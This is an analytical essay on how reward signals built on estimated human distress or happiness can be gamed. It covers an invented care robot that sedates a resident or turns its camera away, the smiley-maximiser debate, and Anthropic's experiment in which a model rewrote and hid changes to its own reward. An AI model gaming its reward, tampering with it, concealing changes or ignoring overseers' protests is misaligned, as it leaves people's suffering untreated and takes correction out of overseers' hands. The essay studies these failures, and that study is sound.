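# Gaming Empathy Signals: Reducing Visible Distress Instead of Suffering

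## From suffering to reward: where an empathy signal can be gamed

Functional empathy is any mechanism that makes a machine's behavior depend on its estimate of how another being feels, whether or not the machine feels anything itself. One way to build it is to reward a learning system whenever the people around it seem to feel better. The system may learn to help people, but it may also learn to game the signal, which means increasing the measured reward without improving how people feel, or while making them feel worse.

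Suppose a nursing-home robot uses a camera to watch a resident with advanced dementia who has a broken hip and cannot say so. Software turns the picture into a distress score, and the robot learns whatever behaviour lowers it. The robot could call a nurse, who gets the pain treated. It could give the resident a sedative to stop her grimacing. It could teach her not to complain by keeping her company when she is quiet and leaving when she moans. It could turn its camera to the wall, or stop classing her as a person so that her score no longer counts. All five behaviours improve the score, but only calling the nurse gets her injury any attention.

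The robot is invented, but its parts exist. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, describe robots that recite poems and lead tai chi in a Shenzhen nursing home. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has allowed the company PainChek to market an app that scores pain in non-verbal residents with moderate to severe dementia, and Cole (2026), in *Beyond the Pain Scale*, reports on face-reading pain software in development at the University of Virginia. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a robot whose reward combined children's mood and engagement, both measured from their expressions. More recently, the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed that assistants learn from what users report about themselves. Their examples, quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025),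 include "the level of pain from a headache".

### Reward, policy, proxy and latent state

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a single number, the reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, built a simulated dementia-care robot simple enough to show how these parts fit together. The simulated person is trying to do some shopping and can be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. Each condition is either present or absent, giving sixteen possible states. The robot can stay silent, encourage, hint with a question, or give an instruction. At each step, it loses five points if the person is angry and one point for each of the other conditions present. When the person completes part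 of the task, it gains fifty points, minus a small penalty for the help it gave.

The program keeps one number for each pair of state and action, sixty-four in all, that estimates how many points will follow. After each try, it moves the relevant number a twentieth of the way towards the value the try suggests. It usually takes the action with the highest number, but occasionally takes a random one in case it works better. The finished policy encourages the person whenever they are angry.

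Learned policies closely follow the points that designers assign. *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy Based on a Developed Model* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, simulated robot that lost three points when the person's mood was negative and gained two when it was positive. When the designers raised the reward for a relevant answer to a hard question from three points to ten, the learned policy changed in three of the eighteen states. A designer who sets the wrong point values should therefore expect a policy that fits them.

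Programmers can look up a simulated resident's anger as a variable, but a real resident's anger is a latent state, which others have to infer from what they observe. To do this, the 2025 robot uses a separate language model that takes a description of the person's behaviour and predicts which of the four conditions hold. Yuan and colleagues note that the prediction may be wrong. On a real ward, designers could base the reward only on this prediction, which would make it a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters.

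This simulation is harmless for two reasons. The robot can only talk, so it cannot sedate anyone, and the simulated anger never comes from an injury. Forgetfulness, confusion and disengagement make anger more likely, but the model has no variable for pain or illness. The designers set encouragement to clear the anger 95% of the time, whatever the cause. When the simulated person snaps "I already did it!", the robot answers with praise and sympathy. That is a good response in this simulation, but it would not treat a real person's broken hip.

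### The five links

Research on pain already has a vocabulary for the path from a private feeling to somebody else's response. *Increased Pain Intensity Is Associated with Greater Verbal Communication Difficulty* sets out three stages, in which a person has an internal experience, encodes it in a message of words, gestures and other behaviour, and leaves the recipient to draw inferences. *Communicating and understanding pain* carries the sequence on to the clinician's judgement and choice of treatment. For a machine that learns from a reward it helps to split the recipient's part more finely, which gives five links:

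1. Suffering: how badly things feel to the resident. Nobody else can observe this directly.
2. Outward expression, or visible distress: the grimaces, moans, agitation and complaints in which suffering shows.
3. Observation: whatever the camera and microphone pick up of that expression.
4. The estimate: a score for the resident's suffering, which the state model (the part of the system that infers feelings) computes from the recording.
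5. Scope: the set of beings whose scores count. The system adds up their scores, and the total with a minus sign in front is the reward.

The reward is $R = -\sum_{i \in S} \hat{s}_i$, where $S$ is the set of beings in scope and $\hat{s}_i$ is the estimated suffering of being $i$. The formula doesn't include actual suffering, which affects the reward only through the links between the two and has no effect wherever one of those links fails.

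Treating the hip changes the first link, and the later links change as a result. The sedative cuts the connection between suffering and expression, at least at a dose that quiets the resident without relieving her pain. How well this would work depends on how the score is built. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* describes one app's score, which has a maximum of 42 points. A three-second scan checks nine features of the face, and a member of staff then checks thirty-three more items by hand. Twenty-five of the points concern the face, the voice and movement, all of which a sedative can dampen whether or not it relieves the pain. The FDA restricts this class of software to conscious patients, forbids its use as a stand-alone diagnostic tool, and lists among its risks that a falsely low reading leaves pain untreated. A robot that learned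 from such a score alone would breach the stand-alone rule from the start, and it would also breach the rule about conscious patients if it sedated the resident heavily enough to make her unconscious.

Teaching the resident not to complain also weakens the connection between what she feels and what she shows. *Pain*, a 2023 review of pain behaviour, accepts that rewards and penalties can change how people show pain in controlled settings, but denies that this explains much of how people communicate pain in general. *A child in pain* (Craig, 2020) says that other people shape deliberate expressions of pain more than reflexive ones. If so, a count of complaints is easier to game this way than a reading of facial expressions, since the resident may stop calling out long before she stops wincing.

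Turning the camera to the wall breaks the observation link. The robot gets full reward if its software reports no distress whenever it finds no grimace, but no reward if the software treats an empty picture as missing data. Reclassifying the resident as something whose distress doesn't count breaks the last link, because the reward calculation then leaves out her distress.

None of the robot's options tampers with the estimate, but a system able to retrain or edit its own state model could make that model interpret a grimace as a habit rather than a sign of pain. Outsiders would struggle to notice because they have no direct measure of pain to compare with the estimate. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) checked the app on 103 American nursing-home residents against the Abbey Pain Scale, which also relies on an observer's rating. The two tools agreed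 in 92.7% of cases of no pain and 69.1% of cases of mild pain. Similarly, *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* tested its face-reading model for people with dementia against a measure of facial movement. Such studies are useful, but because they compare one set of outward signs with another, they cannot show how often both miss pain.

People take some of these routes too. *Social drives 1*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, proposes that the human brain produces reward when a friend seems happy and punishment when a friend seems to suffer. This gives people a reason to help, but on Byrnes's account it also gives them a reason to look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, or talk themselves into believing that the sufferer is fine. In the terms above, these are failures of observation, scope and estimate, respectively.

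### Plans, habits and mistakes

Computer scientists often call the gaming of a reward "reward hacking". *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says it occurs when, for some situation and action, the proxy reward is far higher than the true reward. This definition is convenient for mathematics, and a general theory of why such gaps open builds on similar ideas, but it leaves out how the gap arose. It covers both a robot that deliberately deceives its camera and one that misreads a face by mistake, and anyone repairing the robot needs to know which happened.

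Suppose first that training alone has produced the behaviour. In this invented example, the distress score is 8 while the hip hurts, so the robot loses eight points a minute. If it calls the nurse, the pain relief takes twenty minutes to work and the score then falls to 1, so the robot loses 200 points over the hour. If it gives a sedative that lowers the score to 1 after ten minutes without relieving the pain, it loses 130. If it keeps its camera to the wall for the hour, it loses nothing, provided the software reads an empty picture as calm. During training, the robot happens to turn its camera away while the resident is grimacing. The losses stop, and the number for "turn away when distress is high" goes up a little. After enough repetitions it is the highest number in its row. The robot never represents the camera, the resident's pain or its own reward. A robot controlled by a table of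 sixty-four numbers, like the one in the simulation, could acquire this habit even though the table has no room for a plan.

In a similar, well-known case, a program trained to play a boat-racing video game earned points for passing checkpoints, so it circled them and never finished the course. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the program as working out that this would maximise its score. That wording suggests more thought than the behaviour requires, since trial and error with points would be enough to produce it.

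Planned gaming requires a system to represent how its signal arises and to choose an action because it will raise that signal. The same work by Anthropic shows that language models can do this. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with political flattery, and then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. It rewrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model with ordinary training in helpfulness never did so in 100,000 trials. The setting was artificial because the researchers told the models that they were in training and gave them a private space to reason in, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a deployed robot would do the same.

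An honest error involves neither a plan nor a habit shaped by the reward. In one run of the dementia simulation, the person reasonably asked what to do next, and the robot mistook the question for forgetfulness. Human observers make similar mistakes. *Parental Pain Catastrophizing, Communication Ability, and Post-surgical Pain Outcomes* notes that people with intellectual disabilities may show pain by freezing or even laughing, which strangers easily misread.

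The three problems need different fixes. Better sensors and more varied training data should reduce honest error. Bolting the camera in place stops a trained habit of turning it, until further training finds the next easiest way to raise the reward. A system that plans could start looking for another way immediately. In practice the three overlap, because training can exploit honest errors. If the state model classifies laughter as contentment, and a resident laughs when she is in pain, a policy that leaves her in pain will earn reward and training will reinforce it. *Social drives 1* makes a similar point about people, that their failures of sympathy are "not just a passive mistake, but also come along with incentives".

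### When calming is the right thing to do

Lowering visible distress can still be right. To judge when, it helps to distinguish displeasure, suffering and welfare, which a single distress score conflates.

Displeasure is the unpleasantness of a particular feeling. The international definition of pain, reproduced in Andersen (2021), *This is not the end*, describes it as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience", so pain has a sensory side and an unpleasant one. The two may be partly separable. Carnegie Mellon University reports that a team under Gregory Corder has located the part of the brain that makes pain feel miserable and developed a gene therapy aimed at that misery. Suffering is broader and covers how bad things feel to the resident overall, including fear that the pain will not stop or that nobody will come. She can suffer without being able to report it. According to the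 notes to the pain definition, quoted in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, an inability to communicate does not rule pain out.

Welfare is how well the resident's life goes for her, and it may include more than how she feels now. *Social drives 1* gives the example of someone who finds meaning in a struggle and would not thank a sympathetic friend for ending it. The broken hip is a simpler example. A dose large enough to make the resident unconscious would also end her pain while it lasted. The robot's score would be accurate in showing less suffering for those hours, but she would still have an untreated fracture when she woke. Even a reward that tracked her suffering perfectly would not reflect that harm until she felt pain from it.

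Calming goes well when a person's visible distress falls because their suffering has eased, and when they don't lose something that matters more to them. Soothing touch can work this way. According to *Pain*, it reduces infants' pain during medical procedures and experimentally produced pain in adults, though its value for adults' clinical pain is unclear. Under general anaesthesia, a patient lies still because they feel nothing. A muscle relaxant given alone would produce the same stillness in someone who felt every cut. In that case, as in thought experiments about machines that maximise smiles, the outward sign doesn't match what the person feels.

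Palliative sedation shows how much checking is needed to ensure that reducing visible distress also reduces suffering. *Family members' experiences of palliative sedation* defines it as the monitored use of drugs to reduce or remove awareness at the end of life, to relieve suffering that nothing else can, in a way the patient, family and staff find ethically acceptable. Poor pain relief alone does not justify it. *Beyond the Ladder*, a 2026 guide to pain treatment, recommends that clinicians address reversible causes and improve the treatment of each symptom before judging the suffering refractory, meaning resistant to all these measures. *New recommendations on palliative sedation* summarises German and European guidance that doctor and patient should make this judgement together and that the form and duration of sedation should suit the individual.

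These rules are unclear in places. Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010), in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, objected that the earlier European framework did not make clear what counts as refractory, or how refractory symptoms relate to intolerable suffering. Clinicians also don't always follow the rules. *Propofol for palliative sedation* calls consent a central safeguard but finds several studies in which clinicians began sedation without prior consent from patient or family, though poor record-keeping may explain some of this. When a patient cannot decide and no relative is available, clinicians may have to act on their own view of the patient's best interests. The resident with the broken hip could easily be in that position, and her care then depends on whether somebody asks why she is distressed. Staff do not always ask. Orchard Care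 Homes, in a case study it submitted to England's care regulator, the CQC, described many prescriptions of antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia, with little apparent thought for what they were communicating through their distress.

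## Machines that maximize smiles: the thought experiments and the dispute over them

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a three-page column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed giving machines the right emotions so that they would be safe even when they were far more intelligent than people. He thought that the familiar alternative, laws like those binding the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, was hopelessly ambiguous. In a follow-up, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he compared such laws to the fixed rules of an old-fashioned expert system and predicted that they would not work.

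Hibbard's own plan had two steps. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise "happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions, human voices and human body language". They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the complex machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard also wanted the machines to learn to predict people's future happiness and to value that, presumably so that they would not make people smile now in ways that made them miserable later. He described the intended result as unconditional love for all humans. In the terms used for the nursing-home robot, the recogniser is a state model that stops learning once engineers install it, and the scope includes everyone.

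### Molecular smileys

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, used Hibbard's column as an example of how to fail. Suppose engineers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If the network also classified a tiny drawing of a smiley as a smiling face, a superintelligent machine that used the network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys.

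The objection depends on timing. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so its programmers see nothing wrong and never get the chance to label a molecular smiley as a mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard in an email that by the time the machine can make these smileys, the programmers' "frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces".

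In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks can learn.

In his essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that telling two pictures apart is a different problem from deciding which of them counts as a smile. A computer can do the first by comparing pixels, but for the second it needs a rule, and nothing in a picture marks it as a good example of a smile. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible pictures and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled examples is consistent with an enormous number of those sortings. If the examples are three smiles and some frowns, cats and boats, a rule that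 counts molecular smileys as smiles fits them perfectly, and so does a rule that doesn't, so which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

He illustrates the danger with a story that he admits may be untrue. Army researchers trained a network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks and fifty of empty forest. It then sorted a hundred new photographs without a mistake, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

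Hibbard gave a better answer than the charge of contradiction in an email of June 2006. He accepted that the machine must classify things as people do, and argued that it would learn to if agreement with people reinforced its classifications. People agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human being. By then he had also given up hard-wiring. In his 2004 version, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Another set learns behaviour that makes those people happy.

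Later evidence supports Hibbard on the narrow point about smileys, since a current AI model will answer no if asked whether a drawn smiley is a happy person. But his revision requires the machine to produce human agreement, and agreement, like happiness, has outward signs. Yudkowsky predicted that the machine would mass-produce things resembling a programmer who says yes. The design is also circular, because the people whom the machine recognises confirm its idea of who counts as a person. If the machine could influence either whom it recognises or what they confirm, it could change both.

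With molecular smileys, the estimate is wrong because the state model attributes happiness to an object that feels nothing. The scope is also wrong because the object is counted as a being. The nursing-home robot's reward subtracted distress, so it gained by dropping sufferers from its scope, while adding a contented person would have gained it nothing. Hibbard's machine would instead gain by enlarging its scope, because its reward adds up happiness and each smiling addition raises the total.

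Hibbard saw part of this problem. In the same email he suggested averaging people's happiness, so that increasing their number would not by itself raise the machine's score, and scoring the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would not kill the miserable. The rule about the dead works as long as the machine classes them as people. Averaging doesn't exclude the smileys. If eight billion people average six out of ten and the machine adds eight billion smileys that score ten, the average rises to eight without making any person happier.

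### Paralysed faces and dopamine drips

Even if the recogniser were perfect, accepting every real human smile and nothing else, Yudkowsky expects that the machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. In a tamer version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that the machine satisfies its goal as written in a way that its programmers never intended.

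The state model is correct here, because real people are smiling. The link between feeling and expression is broken, as it is with the sedative in the nursing home, so a better classifier would not help. Hibbard's longer list of signs, which includes voices and body language, would make the deception harder. But all of those signs are movements of the body, and a machine with enough control over bodies could produce them all.

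Bostrom then changes the goal from making people smile to making them happy, and the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes two similar examples to argue against them. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that a computer programmed to maximise pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a machine that rewires people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars".

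If the pleasure is real, all five links hold. People feel wonderful and look it, the sensors pick that up, the state model scores it correctly and everyone counts. Any failure lies outside the chain, which starts from how people feel and leaves out how well their lives are going. Whether there is a failure is partly an ethical question. Someone who believes welfare is only pleasure could object to the use of force, but would have to count the outcome as a success.

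Writers often treat these examples as the same, and the least believable one gets most of the attention. An anonymous commenter under Yudkowsky's essay called the smiley-covered universe one of the stupidest examples he could have picked, and proposed a machine that doses the water supply with something like soma, the drug that keeps everyone content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. That is a better example because it needs no molecular engineering and because an outside observer might be unable to tell whether the drug makes people truly content, which would put the case with the electrodes, or only placid, which would put it with the paralysed faces.

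### Would a clever machine see that nobody meant this?

Loosemore thinks all these stories contradict themselves. His argument concerns a type of design he calls "Canonical Logical AI", in which the machine stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and picks whatever action has the highest expected value. The stories assume this machine would follow its reasoning to the dopamine drip and then refuse to reconsider. He calls that assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

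Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. So when the programmers point out that the drip is plainly the product of a design error, it has every reason to believe them, and the thought experiment works only if the machine replies "I don't care". A machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would notice the conflict. Loosemore expects it to redesign itself into something more like a human mind, in which many weak constraints shape each decision and no single goal statement can override the rest.

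The usual answer is that the machine may understand exactly what its makers meant and not care, as in Loosemore's imagined reply. I see no contradiction in that.

 

Suppose the machine's goal is to maximise pleasure and the programmers protest. Their protest is good evidence that they made a mistake and that they will try to switch the machine off, but it is no evidence that the drip will produce less pleasure. Because pleasure is its only goal, the machine could doubt every one of its beliefs and still find no reason to stop.

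Loosemore's argument works for a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest then bears directly on whether the plan achieves the goal. But the programmers have to build that goal in early, before there is a superintelligence they can ask how to do it. In another comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Rob Bensinger grants that the idea of a superintelligence too dim to understand human values may make no sense. He worries instead about an earlier machine, which might be good enough at programming to build its own successors while still understanding people badly.

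Loosemore replies to part of this by suggesting that engineers could add code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had called that an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before asking them. He is right that the order matters, because the rewiring story is mainly a problem when the machine's score rises as the programmers agree, rather than when a rule forbids it to act until they do. The difficulty with such a rule is defining agreement in a way that excludes consent won by deceiving or pressuring the programmers.

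There is now a little evidence on whether a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, a language model sometimes hid changes it had made to its own reward. This is hard to explain unless the model had some grasp that people would object, but whatever it understood did not stop it.

### Does a machine trained on smiles want smiles?

Yudkowsky and Hibbard both assumed that a machine rewarded for smiles would end up pursuing them. Some alignment researchers have since questioned this with a simpler thought experiment, in which a person watches an AI agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its antics make them smile. The usual predictions are that a clever enough agent will seize the button or paralyse the person's face. These researchers object that, in most training methods, reward only strengthens whatever computation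 led up to it. If the agent is rewarded after telling a joke to somebody nearby, it becomes more likely to tell jokes when people are near. Like the nursing-home robot that learned to turn its camera away, the agent may end up with a set of habits that used to earn reward, and never want smiles for their own sake. People are a partial precedent, since many refuse a drug they expect to feel wonderful because they don't want to become addicted.

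Critics answer that training favours compact solutions. A single simple goal and a general ability to plan take up less space than thousands of separate habits, so a more capable agent may come to pursue one goal, either smiles or something that accompanied smiles in training. Defenders of the objection reply that planning everything from scratch is slow, and that a network with limited time to compute will keep its habits. Both sides argue mostly from general principles.

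Whether a trained system pursues reward probably depends on its design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network that chooses between two levers and receives its own past rewards as an input. When the experimenter swaps the levers, the network picks the wrong one perhaps five times, gets no reward, and then abruptly switches to the other without further training. A simple learner that had only acquired a habit would need more training to lose it. The network's behaviour therefore tracks reward, but this doesn't show that it would seize control of the levers if it could.

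Even where the objection succeeds, it is only partly reassuring, because an agent with a bundle of habits doesn't care about welfare either, and if it keeps learning after release, it can discover a sedative by accident. The objection does weaken these stories as forecasts, since nobody has good grounds to predict molecular smileys, paralysed faces or the drip in particular.

The stories are much stronger as counterexamples. Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for recognised happiness as a way to make them love people. One coherent case in which the reward is high and people are badly off shows that the reward alone cannot guarantee this. Later theorems about proxies support the same point more generally. Thought experiments cannot show how often a real system would find such a case or how much power it would need.

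### The proposal returns

Two of the most prominent researchers in reinforcement learning have revived Hibbard's idea in a more careful form. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems which learn by imitating people, or from experts who judge an answer before anyone has tried it, can't get far beyond what people already know. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens after the system acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Someone with a headache could report how much it hurts, and the assistant would use the reports to improve the medication it recommends.

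No single signal would suit every user, so they suggest two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward built from signals in the world. At the upper level, a second learning process uses the user's feedback, such as a satisfaction rating, to adjust how the reward selects and combines those signals, with the aim of raising the user's satisfaction. In a simple version the reward is $r = \sum_k w_k x_k$, where each $x_k$ is a signal such as hours of sleep and each $w_k$ is its weight, which the upper level adjusts. This resembles Hibbard's 2004 design more than his 2001 design, because the definition of success keeps changing in response to people.

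Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in an agent that learns from experience, because it could notice that it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. If it began turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern could alter its reward before it used up the planet. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another when they catch somebody gaming the system, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

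Steven Byrnes replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), describing how an agent could game each of the suggested rewards. An agent rewarded for its user's steps could strap the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug them. If the reward included signals of distress and happiness, the agent could force people, or alter them, to give more happy signals and fewer distressed ones.

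He doesn't think the second level helps. Suppose it sets weights on a hundred signals. If every possible combination leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, even a clever method for choosing among them will pick a terrible option. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A shorter horizon, such as fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. They also can't rely much on the argument that training may leave only habits, because the agents they propose plan with a world model that predicts both events and reward.

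Byrnes limits his criticism to future agents that learn almost everything from reward. He regards the kindness of today's chatbots as some evidence of real good behaviour, because they learned most of their behaviour from human writing. He also thinks a reward that produces real compassion probably exists, though nobody yet knows how to write it.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver had already suggested, cautiously, that a system able to understand people's "distress signals and their happiness signals" would stop making paperclips once doing so upset them. He said that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton and Byrnes later exchanged replies on X. In September 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference in the city that certain organisations and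 people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer the paint shaker example.

Much of the disagreement depends on how powerful the agent is. If a system has little power over its users, their complaints remain informative, and the correction Silver and Sutton describe could work well. Byrnes assumes an agent that can control the complaints. His conclusion that every combination of signals is dangerous is much less secure for weaker systems, which may never find the worst strategies or may be unable to carry them out.

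However, an agent need not be powerful if its user is weak. Feedback can correct an agent only if somebody can recognise that the treatment is wrong and say so. The user of the assistant that adjusts headache medication can complain that the new pills leave her groggy, but the nursing-home resident can't correct her robot that way.

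## How systems have been built to respond to the modelled states of others

Hibbard's machine and Silver and Sutton's health assistant are proposals, but researchers have trained several smaller systems whose behaviour depends on an estimate of someone else's state. One decodes a partner's expression, another simulates trading places with a cat, and a third learns from a language model that plays an unhappy user. A fourth is trained to process other people much as it processes itself. In each system, gaming or error can occur at a different point between the other's suffering and the system's reward.

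### Sharing a partner's hunger

Capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated this with two agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and then stays low until the agent eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

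The Possessor's reward is based on homeostasis, which means keeping the body within a livable range. A number called the drive, $D$, measures how far the body is from where it should be, and the reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next. To couple the agents, Yoshida and Man add half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \quad w = 0.5, \qquad r_{t+1} \propto D_t - D_{t+1}$$

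An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If only the Partner is hungry, passing the food lowers the Possessor's combined drive by half the difference, or 1.47. Passing the food also gives the Possessor a 10% chance of going hungry itself, which raises the combined drive by 0.29 on average, so sharing is still clearly the better choice. Without the coupling term, only the risk remains, and the Possessor does best by always eating. Because the reward is a change in drive, the Possessor also can't gain overall by starving the Partner and then feeding it, since the penalty for the hunger is at least as large as the reward for relieving it.

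Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. With no empathy, the Possessor looked after only itself. With "cognitive" empathy, it could see the Partner's energy, but its drive depended only on its own. With "affective" empathy, its drive also included the Partner's, but it couldn't see the Partner's energy. "Full" empathy combined the two. Sharing arose reliably only with affective or full empathy, both in this environment and in two larger ones where agents had to carry food around. The affective Possessor passed food often and indiscriminately, while the full Possessor passed it mostly when the Partner was hungry. Seeing that the Partner was starving made no useful difference to a Possessor whose reward didn't depend on it, even though the Partner's starvation ended the run for both.

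In those experiments the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. The last experiment is closer to real life because the Possessor had to infer that level. A fixed, randomly generated neural network turned each agent's energy into five numbers that served as its visible expression. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner. The coupling term used this decoded estimate. As a check, Yoshida and Man repeated the experiment with untrained decoders. The results below are average survival times, in steps, from an environment where the Possessor carries food along a row of five cells. In type A the Possessor observes the Partner's raw expression, and in type B it observes the decoded estimate.

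| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, type A | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, type B | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, type A | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, type B | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Training the decoder more than doubled survival in the full condition. In the right-hand column, the untrained decoder turns expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers, yet Possessors coupled to those numbers still kept the pair alive at least three times as long as uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and suspect it is related to energy being continuous in this environment. The result is a reason not to judge a state model by results alone, since an agent with a poor estimate of its partner's state can still look moderately caring.

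The trained decoder works because both agents have the same body and express hunger in the same way. People vary more than that, and some laugh when they are in pain. A care robot also has no pain of its own to teach it what pain looks like. In the simulation, the Possessor can change the Partner's expression only by feeding it. If the Possessor could instead put a contented mask on the Partner, it could receive as much reward for doing that as for feeding it.

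### Trading places with a cat

An older design relies even more on the assumption that others are like oneself. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates future reward with a neural network instead of a table like the dementia robot's sixty-four numbers. Its Empathic DQN also estimates what the situation would be worth to the learner if it and the other agent switched places.

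A second network learns a weighted average of the two values, and the agent acts on that. The number towards which this network trains is

$$y_{\text{emp}} = \beta\,y_{\text{self}} + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{\text{swap}}, a)$$

Here $y_{\text{self}}$ is the usual estimate of the agent's own present and future reward, and $s_{\text{swap}}$ is the next situation with the two agents' positions exchanged. $Q$ is the agent's ordinary estimate of its own future reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The weight $\beta$ sets how selfish the agent is, from 0, where it pursues only its estimate of the other agent's reward, to 1, where it is an ordinary DQN.

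Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a robot that shares a grid with a wandering cat. The robot earns one point for every step it keeps working, up to 500. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat leaves the grid. An ordinary robot therefore benefits from harming the cat, the only thing that can harm it. Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats. They learned more slowly but eventually found a way to survive without harming the cat.

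The robot's estimate of the cat's welfare doesn't depend on the cat's expression. The robot would assign the same value to a sedated cat as to an alert one in the same square, so it gains nothing by making the cat look calm. But the estimate is limited because the robot has learned only about staying in working order. It can count a collision as bad for the cat, but not hunger. Similarly, a nursing-home robot that evaluated a resident's situation as if it were in the resident's bed would not count a broken hip as bad, because its own rewards had never depended on one.

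Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they programmed the exchange of positions by hand, which gives the robot the cat's surroundings even when the cat is out of sight. They also leave open which kinds of reward should carry over to which kinds of agent. They suggest that the method could provide a first guess when a machine meets an unfamiliar sort of agent, and that methods that learn the agent's actual preferences could then take over. Using the method only for a first guess seems sensible, because the guess will be least accurate for the beings least like the machine.

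### A simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent used an emotional reward to train a chatbot, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, to support people in distress. They used another language model in place of the people.

Each simulated user has a personality, a troubling situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel, writes down the user's private thoughts, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and composes the user's next message. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100:

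$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

A simulated user who finishes at 80 gives the chatbot a reward of 0.8. On the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user, the chatbot scored 13.3 before training, and its best trained version scored 79.2. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the user's score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the chatbot's mathematical ability barely changed.

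Wang and colleagues argue that their design limits reward hacking. Many systems use a reward model, a network trained to score replies, which outputs a score without an explanation. Their simulator instead derives each change in a simulated user's mood from that user's personality, history and goals, and anyone can read the reasoning. The researchers also varied the simulated users so that no single trick would please them all, and checked that the chatbot had not just learned to write longer replies.

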